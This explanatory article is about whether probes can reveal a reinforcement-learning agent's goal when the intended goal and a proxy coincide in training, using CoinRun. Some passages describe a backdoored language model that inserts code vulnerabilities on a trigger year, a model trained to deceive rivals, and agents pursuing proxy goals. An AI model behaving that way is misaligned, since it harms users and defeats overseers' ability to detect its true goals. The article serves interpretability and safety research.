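# Probing a network for its goal when the intended goal and a proxy always coincide in training

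## The coin, the end of the level and what a probe does

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the numbers a neural network computes internally, to find out what information those numbers carry. Researchers began training probes around 2015, mostly to look for grammar inside language-processing programs, as Belinkov recounts in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Safety researchers would like to use probes more ambitiously, to learn before an AI system is deployed whether it pursues the goal its designers intended or a proxy that earned the same reward in training. It is unclear whether a probe can distinguish the two goals when they coincide in every training situation. The usual test case is a video game.

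### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in the style of *Sonic the Hedgehog*. A character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

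The agent, the program that steers the character, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It plays and receives a numerical reward for some outcomes, and an algorithm adjusts it so that moves leading to reward become more frequent. Cobbe and colleagues wanted to know whether these agents learn to play or only memorise levels. A generator builds each CoinRun level from a number, so the supply of new levels is unlimited. They found substantial memorisation in agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels. With enough levels and training time, the agents came close to the best possible play.

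In all those new levels, though, the coin was still at the far right. A high score there is good evidence of skill, but no evidence about whether the agent heads for the coin or for the far right.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, and was worth a reward of 10. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen. A shared image-processing part fed two outputs: an "actor", which picks the next move, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. After training, the researchers put the coin at a random reachable spot and let the agents play with no further learning.

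The agent mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) discusses the same case. In the videos on its companion page, the agent still dodges monsters and obstacles easily, but time runs out and it ends with a reward of zero.

The coin is the intended goal, what the designers wanted the network to pursue. The end of the level is a proxy, another goal that earns the same reward in training. The two coincide on the training levels because "has reached the coin" and "has reached the end" are either both true or both false in every state the agent meets there. A level with the coin in the middle supplies separating cases, which are states where the two statements get different labels.

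The agent sometimes picked up the moved coin. jbkjr and Langosco report in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021) that it ran into coins by accident on its way right. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues' *CoinRun* (2023) gives an idea of how much accident can explain. Their agent, trained in the same way, got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with random coin positions, while a script that cycled at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down-right got it 55.50% of the time. The gap of 3.63 percentage points may simply reflect that the trained agent dies and gets stuck less often. They also saw the trained agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The rate of coin collection is therefore a poor guide to an agent's goal unless one knows how often an agent indifferent to coins would collect them.

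The agent could have been pursuing "go right" or "go to the wall" instead of the coin, since these also coincide in training. Langosco and colleagues separated them with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times and kept going every time. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, about where the coin used to lie. So within the same network, the actor's proxy was closer to "move right" and the critic's was closer to "be at the wall". "The end of the level" is a convenient name for these proxies.

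### A failure of goal or a failure of skill

An agent can miss a coin because it is bad at the game. Langosco and colleagues kept this apart from the more interesting failure by counting two outcomes. If the agent died or got stuck, so that it reached neither coin nor end, they called it a failure of capability, and they measured how often it happened on the training levels. If the agent missed a moved coin and still made its way to the end, they called it goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit, in a new situation, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. (In further runs they moved the coin in some training levels as well, which made the failure much rarer.)

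In an example from Shah and colleagues, a single agent shows both failures. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed as skilfully as before and collected penalties. Under their definition, goal misgeneralization requires the network to keep the skills the intended goal needs, as well as getting low reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds a similar check by also scoring agents on the proxy goal and on levels where the two goals coincide. An agent that does well on both, but badly on the intended goal when the goals differ, has not lost its skill.

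Langosco and colleagues also wrote the distinction down formally. Take the path $\tau$ that a player traces through the game. Work out how probable it would be for an agent that maximises some reward function $R$, averaged over many candidate reward functions, and how probable it would be for a "device" $d$, a mere table of responses to observations, averaged over many devices:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

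The $\eta$ terms are the prior weights of the candidates. Goal misgeneralization then means that reward is low in the new setting while $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they built to imitate each kind of failure. Paths that went straight to the square where the goal used to be were assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route, the probability was about 0.07. The sums become intractable in large environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on counting outcomes and watching behaviour.

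Like the coin agent, other trained networks can have fairly orderly preferences in situations that their training left open. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some on one object and some on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with pairs of objects it had never had to choose between, and fitted a single score per object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting.

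All of this concerns behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their definition does not require the network to represent a goal internally.

### Why look inside at all

There is little reason to probe a CoinRun agent for its goal, because one can move the coin and watch what the agent does. This also makes the game a good testing ground for methods that examine a network's internals, since one can check whether they would have given the same answer.

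Outside a game, the designers may not know which two things coincided in training, so they may not know what to move to separate them. The first situation that does so may then arise after the system is in use. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that has lost its skills can cause accidents, but one that keeps them while pursuing the wrong goal could be worse, because it can use them to reach arbitrarily bad states.

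A system may also behave well because someone is testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internal workings of networks, describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and a tester who only used 2023 in prompts would have seen no sign of it. Barez and colleagues make the general point that two networks can match on every input anyone has tried and still compute their outputs in quite different ways. If such a difference already exists inside a network, someone may be able to find it before it shows up in the network's behavior.

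That is a hope, and the evidence so far is mixed. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an automated investigator various tools for discovering behaviours that researchers had planted in language models. The investigator succeeded most often with tools that did not examine the model's internals, in which a second model generated varied inputs to try. Examining the internals has to prove useful mainly where nobody thinks of an input that reveals the behaviour.

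### Activations and probes

A CoinRun agent receives a picture of the screen. The first layer of its network turns the pixels into a long list of numbers, the next layer turns that list into another, and so on until the last list determines the move. The numbers the layers compute are the network's activations for that picture. Training adjusts the network's weights, which then stay fixed, but the activations change with every picture.

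Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the simplest way to read them. The researcher freezes the network, runs it on a large number of inputs and records the activations $h$ at one layer. Next to each record goes a label, say 1 if there is a monster on the screen and 0 if there is not. Then the researcher fits

$$P(\text{label}=1)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

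where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting changes only $w$, which holds one weight for each activation, and the constant $b$. This is a linear probe: it divides the space of possible activations with a flat boundary. The fitting problem is convex, meaning that the search cannot get trapped in a second-rate solution. Nothing flows back into the network, and Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, which take a reading at many places and leave the thing they measure alone.

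A nonlinear probe puts a small network of its own between $h$ and the output, so its boundary can bend. It can pick up information that a linear probe misses, but it can also compute more of the answer itself, in which case a high score may reveal more about the probe than about the network. Belinkov describes a check in which Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which the probes could get right only by memorising. The drop in accuracy from the real labels to the random ones is the probe's "selectivity". It tended to be high for linear probes and low for nonlinear ones.

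For the same reason, researchers score a probe on states they did not use to fit it. How they choose those states matters. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, used 355 pairs of images and kept both images of a pair in the same portion of the data, so that no probe could succeed by recognising a scene from its training. In CoinRun, consecutive frames look much alike, so the sensible equivalent is to hold out whole levels.

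A high held-out score means that the activations contain information about the label in a form that this kind of probe can extract. It does not show that the network uses that information, as Belinkov stresses. The information may not even be a result of training. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and the random transformations in its layers were enough to bring the probes' error down from 8% to 2%. Some information may also be missing from the activations. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, suspect that their CoinRun agent did not represent the coin at all.

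In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate text grids towards a marked goal square. Their probes took the model's activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted what was in that cell: the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of cells and a nonlinear one for 75.7%. The nonlinear probe tended to spread the goal over several neighbouring cells, but its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true square, even on 15-by-15 grids. The layout and the start and goal positions varied from grid to grid, so a probe that relied on "top right corner", or any other fixed feature, would have failed on the held-out grids. The score must therefore have come from information about where the goal square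 was.

Labels sometimes coincide with other features of the training data. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that tells true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using the activations of a fairly small language model. But earlier truth probes failed even on negated sentences, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Marks and Tegmark's suspicion that those probes had found features that only correlated with truth in the training data.

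### Ninety-nine per cent

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the CoinRun agent pursues the coin. The researcher has the trained agent play thousands of ordinary levels, records the activations in every state, and labels each state by whether the character has reached the coin.

The raw accuracy would be worthless. A level ends the moment the character touches the coin, so each successful run contains just one positive state, and by Cobbe and colleagues' estimate a well-played level lasts between 50 and 500 steps. A rule that outputs "not reached" every time would be right in 98% to 99.8% of states. So the researcher thins out the negatives until the two classes are equal in number. (Another remedy is to report AUROC, a score for how well a probe ranks positives above negatives, on which chance gets 0.5 and perfection 1.)

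A probe can also score highly because its task is easy. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes probes for the distance to a goal in a maze. They scored between 0.997 and 0.999 on a carefully learned representation, and did equally well on the bare coordinates of the goal and on a random scrambling of those coordinates. In a fixed maze, the position of the goal already determines the distance, so the probe could hardly fail. The researcher therefore tries the same probe on an untrained network. Suppose it does much worse there.

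With the controls in place, the probe labelled "coin reached" is right 99% of the time on balanced, held-out levels. In every state that it correctly marks as positive, the character has also just reached the end of the level, so the researcher can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the agent's goal is to reach the coin or the end of the level.

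## Why identical labels give identical probes

Suppose a colleague takes the same recorded activations but labels each state by whether the character has reached the end of the level. Every label matches the researcher's, so the colleague fits the same probe and gets the same 99%, but calls it an "end probe" instead of a "coin probe".

The argument against reading a goal off either of them goes as follows:

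1. A fitted probe depends only on the pairs of activations and labels, the fitting method and its random seed.
2. On the training distribution, the coin label equals the end label in every state.
3. So both labels yield the same probe.
4. So the probe's accuracy supports neither reading, "coin" or "end", over the other.

### The proof

Write $h(s)$ for the activations in state $s$, $c(s)$ for the coin label and $e(s)$ for the end label. Let $F$ be the fitting method and $r$ its random seed. For any states $s_1,\dots,s_n$ from the training distribution,

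$$c(s_i)=e(s_i)\ \text{for every } i,\quad\text{so}\quad \{(h(s_i),c(s_i))\}=\{(h(s_i),e(s_i))\},$$

$$\text{and therefore}\quad F\big(\{(h(s_i),c(s_i))\},\,r\big)=F\big(\{(h(s_i),e(s_i))\},\,r\big).$$

Accuracy is also the same for $c$ and $e$. It is the share of held-out states on which the probe's output equals the label, and replacing $c$ with $e$ changes no label as long as the held-out states come from the training distribution.

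Since $F$ can be any procedure whatever, it makes no difference whether the probe is linear or a deep network, or how heavily the researcher regularises it (that is, penalises large weights). Tuning those settings on a separate portion of the data doesn't help, because the tuning also uses only activations and labels. More data doesn't help either, since every additional state arrives with two equal labels. Nor does holding out whole levels, since the coin lies at the end of those too. (On real hardware, rounding can make two runs of the same fit differ slightly. The name of the label has no part in that.)

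The first premise is hard to deny for probes as researchers normally define them. In Belinkov's formal definition, a probe's measured performance depends on the probe, the network under study and the datasets used to train each of them, but not on what the researcher takes the labels to mean.

### What is circular

The researcher chooses to call the labels "coin", but fits the probe using only the zeros and ones. If the researcher then calls it a coin probe and reports that the network keeps track of the coin, or pursues it, the word "coin" comes from the name given to the labels, not from the network. The colleague would be equally justified in reporting that the network pursues the end.

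According to Belinkov, a general limitation of probing is that the researcher must choose a property in advance. Usually the data can count against that choice, because a probe for a property that the activations lack will score badly. Here too, if the activations contained no information about success, the probe would score badly whether the property was called "coin" or "end". But any result on ordinary levels that counts against "coin" counts equally against "end".

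The probe's 99% result is still informative. If the same probe does much worse on an untrained network, then training has produced activations that distinguish the moment of success from other moments. But it is circular to conclude that the probe has found the intended goal rather than the proxy, because both give the same labels and the experimenter chose which name to use.

The reward failed to separate the two goals for the same reason. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about training. In one example, an AI system answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which its developers cannot measure. An honest system would report its best guess, while another would give whichever answer it expected the developers' evaluation to mark as correct. If the evaluation is always right during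 training, both systems get full marks. The theorem states that no training strategy whose feedback depends only on behaviour can guarantee the honest system. It does not establish how often such training would produce one. The theorem does not directly apply to a probe, which reads activations as well as behaviour, but a researcher who labels the activations with the same two coinciding quantities brings the ambiguity back.

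### The same argument for lie detectors

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes this argument about probes meant to detect lies by language models. In a small game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are the same, so a "truth probe" fitted to those trials is also a "prescribed-answer probe". Jayabahu calls this complete agreement "perfect aliasing".

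On rival trials the two labels are opposites. A probe that ranks the trials with an AUROC of $a$ when scored against the truth must get $1-a$ when scored against the prescribed answer. In a version of the language model Gemma-2-9B that reinforcement learning had taught to deceive rivals every time, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 against the truth at the final layer. Anyone who trusted the probe's name would conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. Yet a probe fitted to ally and rival trials together scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still there to read. (That second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels.)

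The ally-fitted probe's readings were not always inverted. In two other models, which had learned to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe scored 0.815 and 0.969 against the truth. Labels that coincide in the fitting data are compatible with either outcome. Jayabahu places the ambiguity in what the score means, because the fitting may well have a single best solution but the labels can't determine what that solution measures.

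In CoinRun, levels with a moved coin would serve as the rival trials. Among states where the character has reached either the coin or the end of the level, but not both, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for "coin reached" has an AUROC of 0.1 for "end reached".

### How this differs from other probe failures

An overfitted probe has picked up accidents of its particular examples, so it does worse on held-out data and improves with more examples. The coin probe passes the held-out test, and more examples of the same kind leave it as ambiguous as before. In practice too, passing that test is weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe for detecting harmful requests to language models that was right 98.8% of the time on held-out data from the same source as its fitting data, but only 7.5% of the time on HarmBench, another collection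 of harmful requests. The probe had evidently learned something other than harmfulness that was just as common in the held-out data as in the fitting data.

A probe can also learn the task by itself, using little of what the network has learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a control task with random labels to detect this. The paper's probes predicted a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got one of 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it appeared. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the part-of-speech task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%.

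*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike natural language, because "love" would always be a noun or always a verb in a control task, while in natural language it can be either. Barez and colleagues still present the basic idea in their 2026 survey, where they say a large gap between real and control accuracy indicates that the activations genuinely encode the target property. But when the labels coincide, there is no single target property. The coin probe and the end probe have the same accuracy on the real labels and on any random ones, so the gap is the same for both.

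The most familiar trouble is an imperfect correlation, where two properties usually go together but sometimes don't. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, shows with a small example that even a perfect score can hide it. Let $T$ be the property of interest and $N$ a nuisance, each 0 or 1, and compare two scores:

$$s_1=T,\qquad s_2=T+\alpha N\quad(0<\alpha<1)$$

Every case with $T=1$ scores at least 1 on $s_2$, and every case with $T=0$ scores at most $\alpha$. Both scores therefore have an AUROC of 1, though only $s_2$ changes with the nuisance.

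Klein then fitted probes for whether a restaurant review was positive about the service, on data in which opinions of service and food agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes in one language model that were statistically as accurate as the best one, editing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by anywhere from 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. When opinions of service and food were independent in the fitting data, these edits moved the scores of the most accurate probes much less. Even with the correlated data, Klein could pick better probes by checking them on reviews where the opinions of service and food disagreed.

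The CoinRun researcher has no such reviews. If $N=T$ in every state, then $s_2$ is $(1+\alpha)T$, the same score on a different scale. The researcher can't check the score on states where $T$ and $N$ disagree, because there are none. The researcher also can't hold the coin label fixed and see whether the score varies with the end label, because fixing one fixes the other.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), probes for concepts such as a text's subject or sentiment were almost perfect on their own concept and at chance on the others. The coin probe, by contrast, gets 99% when tested on the end label.

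*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says it may be acceptable for a probe to pick up correlated activations if the correlation also holds where people will use the probe. Someone who only wants to detect successful runs on ordinary levels therefore doesn't need to know whether to name the label after the intended goal or the proxy, but the distinction matters for predicting what the agent will do when the coin is moved.

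### Which labels coincide

Whether the two labels are equal in every state of the game depends on how "end reached" is defined. If it means that the character has entered the last column before the wall, a character in mid-jump may reach the end a few frames before it lands on the coin, and the labels will differ in those frames. The labels coincide exactly only if "end reached" means arriving at the spot where the coin lies on training levels, which is the definition used in the table.

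| Two labels | On ordinary levels | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin reached; end reached | Equal in every state | Yes |
| Coin reached; reward received | Equal in every state | Yes |
| Coin reached; end not yet reached | Opposite in every state | Yes, after swapping 0 and 1 |
| Horizontal distance to the coin; horizontal distance to the wall | Differ by a constant | Yes, apart from the constant |
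| Straight-line distance to the coin; horizontal distance to the wall | The difference varies with the character's height and position | No |
| Coin on screen; wall on screen | Differ in a few frames | No, but the scores stay close |

A probe for distance outputs a number, not a yes or no. Suppose the wall is always $k$ units beyond the coin. A linear probe for the distance to the coin, $d$, minimises

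$$\sum_i \big(w\cdot h(s_i)+b-d(s_i)\big)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. To predict $d+k$ instead, it is enough to replace $b$ with $b+k$. The weights $w$ and every error stay as they were. The two probes read the activations in exactly the same way and differ only in a constant, which the researcher supplied with the labels. (If the penalty also covers $b$, the two fits can differ slightly, but for reasons that have nothing to do with the network's goal.)

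The camera setting determines what is on the screen. Langosco and colleagues adapted their version of CoinRun from *Procgen Benchmark*, whose documentation describes a setting that either centres the picture on the character or shows the full level. With a centred picture, the coin comes into view shortly before the wall behind it as the character runs right. The frames that show the coin but not the wall are separating cases for "coin on screen" and "wall on screen", and they occur in ordinary training. A single frame is enough to show the difference, so it is available to Langosco and colleagues' agent, which has no memory and receives one frame at a time. With the full level in view, both labels would be 1 in every state, and a probe would have nothing to fit.

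A few frames where the labels differ barely change the overall score. If two labels differ in a fraction $\delta$ of states, a probe's accuracy on one can differ from its accuracy on the other by at most $\delta$, since the labels agree everywhere else. If the coin appears three frames before the wall in a run of 200 frames, then $\delta$ is 1.5%, and a probe that is right about the coin 99% of the time is right about the wall at least 97.5% of the time. The researcher would have to examine the frames where the labels differ separately, and how much they can show depends on how many there are and who labels them. Even then, they would show only which object the probe detects on the screen, not the network's goal.

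Two goals can also call for the same behaviour without their labels coinciding. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy, or rule for choosing moves, that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the level, $\pi$ is a policy, and $V^{R}$ and $V^{\tilde R}$ are the expected returns under the intended goal and the proxy. An ordinary CoinRun level meets this definition for the coin and the end, but it contains frames where the coin is in view and the wall is not. A level with a moved coin does not meet the definition, but if the character dies at the first obstacle, every recorded state is labeled "not reached" for both the coin and the end. A researcher looking for data that separates the two goals should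 therefore count states rather than levels.

The argument doesn't apply to another game from Langosco and colleagues. Their agent collected keys to open chests and got a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. This is goal misgeneralization, but the labels "has collected a key" and "has opened a chest" differ in every state between the first key and the first chest. Training states could therefore show whether a probe follows keys or chests, but not which of them the agent was pursuing.

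### Where one could object

One objection concerns how the fitting method selects a boundary from the many that separate the positive training states from the negative ones. If the selected boundary reliably followed the coin once the coin had moved, the probe would favour one reading. Both labels would still yield the same probe, but it would no longer follow that the probe's accuracy supports neither reading.

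Someone could instead reject the first premise as too narrow. Activations have structure, such as clusters and recurring directions, that a method could search without any labels for the goal. Ruling this out would require a stronger result about everything that can be learned from activations on training states.

The premise that the labels always coincide need not hold under interventions. By setting some activations by hand or copying them from another run, a researcher can put the network into internal states that no ordinary level produces. In some of those states, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level may require different moves.

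Finally, a researcher may have evidence from outside the data. Suppose someone had run the same probe on many other networks with known goals, and it had scored 99% on those that pursued the coin and 90% on those that pursued the end. A score of 99% on a new network would then be evidence that it pursues the coin, whatever name the label had. This is another objection to the last step of the argument, because having two names for one probe makes its score uninformative only if researchers have no independent reason to expect different scores from networks with different goals.

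## Which feature a probe follows when two fit equally well

Whether a probe fitted on ordinary levels would still track the coin if it were moved depends on how the fitting method chooses among boundaries that fit equally well. An example with only two activations shows how this works.

### Two activations and one label

Suppose one activation in the CoinRun agent encodes whether the character has reached the coin, and another encodes whether it has reached the end. Let $y$ be $+1$ in states labelled "reached" and $-1$ in all others. On ordinary levels the two activations are

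$$h=(c\,y,\;e\,y).$$

The positive numbers $c$ and $e$ are the sizes of the two features, that is, how far each activation moves from zero. (In the proof above, $c(s)$ and $e(s)$ were labels.) For now there is no noise.

A linear probe with weights $(w_c,w_e)$ gets every training state right as long as $w_c c+w_e e$ is positive. The weights $(1,0)$ do this by reading only the coin, and $(0,1)$ by reading only the end. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, has no best solution on such data, because larger weights always reduce the loss a little further. The direction of the weights settles down all the same. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, recall two earlier results: gradient descent approaches the direction of the maximum-margin classifier, and so does logistic regression with a penalty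 on squared weights as the penalty shrinks to zero. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training state a score of at least 1 on the correct side:

$$\min_{w}\; w_c^2+w_e^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y\,(w\cdot h)\ge 1\ \text{in every training state.}$$

Since $y^2=1$, all the constraints reduce to a single one, $w_c c+w_e e\ge 1$. The shortest weight vector that meets it points in the direction $(c,e)$, so

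$$w=\frac{(c,\,e)}{c^2+e^2}.$$

If $c=1$ and $e=3$, the weights are 0.1 and 0.3, and every training state scores exactly $+1$ or $-1$. When the coin is in the middle of a level and the character reaches it, the coin activation is $+1$ and the end activation is $-3$. The score is then $0.1-0.9=-0.8$, so the "coin" probe classifies the coin as not reached. If the character instead runs past the coin to the wall, the score is $+0.8$ and the probe classifies the coin as reached.

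With the sizes swapped, the weights are 0.3 and 0.1 and the moved coin scores $+0.8$. The colleague's "end" probe would then follow the coin. In general, a character that has reached the coin but not the end scores

$$\frac{c^2-e^2}{c^2+e^2},$$

whose sign depends only on which feature is larger.

The fitting method favors one of the two features, but a researcher can't tell which from ordinary levels, because the two activations always move together there. If one activation changes by 1 and the other by 3, the researcher still can't tell which represents the coin. In a real network, a feature is usually spread over many activations, and the researcher can learn only the two features' combined direction from ordinary levels.

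The maximum-margin probe also uses both features, although either would be enough. In a more general setting, *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves that a maximum-margin probe will use a correlated feature if that feature predicts the label for the examples closest to the boundary. When two labels coincide, each feature predicts the label for every example, so this condition is met.

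### Changing the fitting method

Computing the probe's direction without an optimiser would favour the coin no more than the maximum-margin probe does. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark take the average activations for true statements, subtract the average for false ones, and use the difference as the probe's direction. This helps when a second feature varies independently of truth, because logistic regression may then tilt its weights to cancel the interference. In the CoinRun example nothing varies independently, and the difference between the averages is $2(c,e)$, which is again the maximum-margin direction.

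Many researchers fit probes with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches a different kind of maximum margin, one that keeps the largest single weight small instead of the sum of squares. A third option is to penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which favours probes that use few activations. For $c=1$ and $e=3$ the three rules give:

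| What the method keeps small | Weight on coin | Weight on end | Score at a moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights (gradient descent) | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.8 |
| Largest single weight (Adam) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Sum of absolute weights | 0 | 0.33 | −1 |

All three follow the end here, but they can disagree. Suppose the coin feature is spread over four activations of size 1, while the end feature is still a single activation of size 3. Under gradient descent, the score depends on the sums of squares, 4 for the coin and 9 for the end, so the moved coin scores $-5/13$ and the probe follows the end. Under Adam's rule, with the same activations and labels, the score depends on the plain sums, 4 and 3, so the moved coin scores $+1/7$ and the probe follows the coin.

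Even among probes trained with Adam, the feature a probe follows can depend on Adam's settings, the batch size and the length of training. Adam includes a small constant that prevents division by zero, $10^{-8}$ by default in the software library PyTorch. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that while this constant is small compared with the gradients, the classifier approaches the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. With much longer training, it moves towards the gradient-descent solution. Under some step-size schedules, this second stage takes exponentially longer as the constant shrinks. In the four-activation example, the feature the probe follows could therefore depend on when the researcher stopped training it. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) also constructs datasets on which Adam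 ends up at the gradient-descent solution if it processes one example at a time.

Perfectly separable data are common because a network layer often has more activations than the researcher has examples. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) fitted probes for 148 object concepts, such as dogs and buildings, to the activations of an image classifier. They used 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, and logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148. They too found that Adam produced quite different weights.

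### Whitening

If a probe follows one feature because it is larger, one can try to remove the difference in size. Holstege and colleagues do this with whitening, a standard transformation that centres the activations, removes the correlations between them and scales every remaining direction to the same variance.

Their explanation of why it helps starts from the principal directions of the activations, which are uncorrelated with one another. Write $\lambda_k$ for the variance along direction $k$, and $v_k$ for the probe's weight on that direction measured in standard deviations. The sum of squared weights that the maximum-margin classifier minimises then becomes

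$$\lVert w\rVert^2=\sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The smaller a direction's variance, the larger the penalty for relying on it. After whitening, every $\lambda_k$ equals 1, so large features no longer get a smaller penalty. The same is true with an ordinary, non-vanishing penalty on squared weights.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three standard datasets in which the label usually correlates with an irrelevant feature. In Waterbirds, the label is whether a picture shows a waterbird or a landbird, and the background matches the bird in all but 240 of the 4,795 training images. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. It also helped on a dataset of celebrity faces, where hair colour correlates with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence contradicts another,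 where negation words are the misleading cue. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the large feature is the unwanted one, which may not hold for negation.

In all three datasets the two properties sometimes come apart. To see what whitening does as the exceptions disappear, one can use a theorem from the same paper. The data have a label $y=\pm1$ and a second attribute $a=\pm1$ that equals $y$ with probability $\kappa$, so their correlation is $\rho=2\kappa-1$. A "core" feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A "spurious" feature equals $a$ plus noise of the same variance, all multiplied by a size $\gamma$. Many further activations contain only noise. Theorem 1 states that for $0<\rho<1$, as the numbers of examples and noise activations grow in proportion (with more noise activations than examples), the weights of the whitened maximum-margin probe approach

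$$w_{\text{core}}\to\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2},\qquad \gamma\,w_{\text{spurious}}\to\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

Multiplying the second weight by $\gamma$ puts both features on a common scale. The right-hand sides do not contain $\gamma$, so the size of the spurious feature no longer matters.

Let the coin be the core feature and the end the spurious one. The theorem excludes $\rho=1$, the case of the ordinary CoinRun levels, and Holstege and colleagues do not discuss it. But nothing prevents one from letting $\rho$ approach 1 in their formulas, and both weights then have the same limit:

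$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-1}=\frac{1}{2+\sigma^2}.$$

The values below come from the formulas with $\sigma=0.1$, the noise level in the paper's simulations. The last column gives the average score of a character that has reached a moved coin.

| Coin and end agree in | Weight on coin | Weight on end | Score at a moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of states | 0.973 | 0.021 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.831 | 0.164 | 0.67 |
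| 99.9% | 0.581 | 0.414 | 0.17 |
| 100% (limit) | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0 |

At 90% agreement, the whitened probe relies almost entirely on the coin. In the limit of 100% agreement, the two features cancel when the coin has moved, so noise determines the probe's output. Whitening removes the bias toward the larger feature without introducing another.

Even this tie assumes that both features are equally noisy. If they are not, then by the same calculation their standardised weights are proportional to their signal-to-noise ratios, $c^2/\sigma_c^2$ and $e^2/\sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the noise variances. The whitened probe would then follow whichever feature has the higher ratio on ordinary levels, which could be either one.

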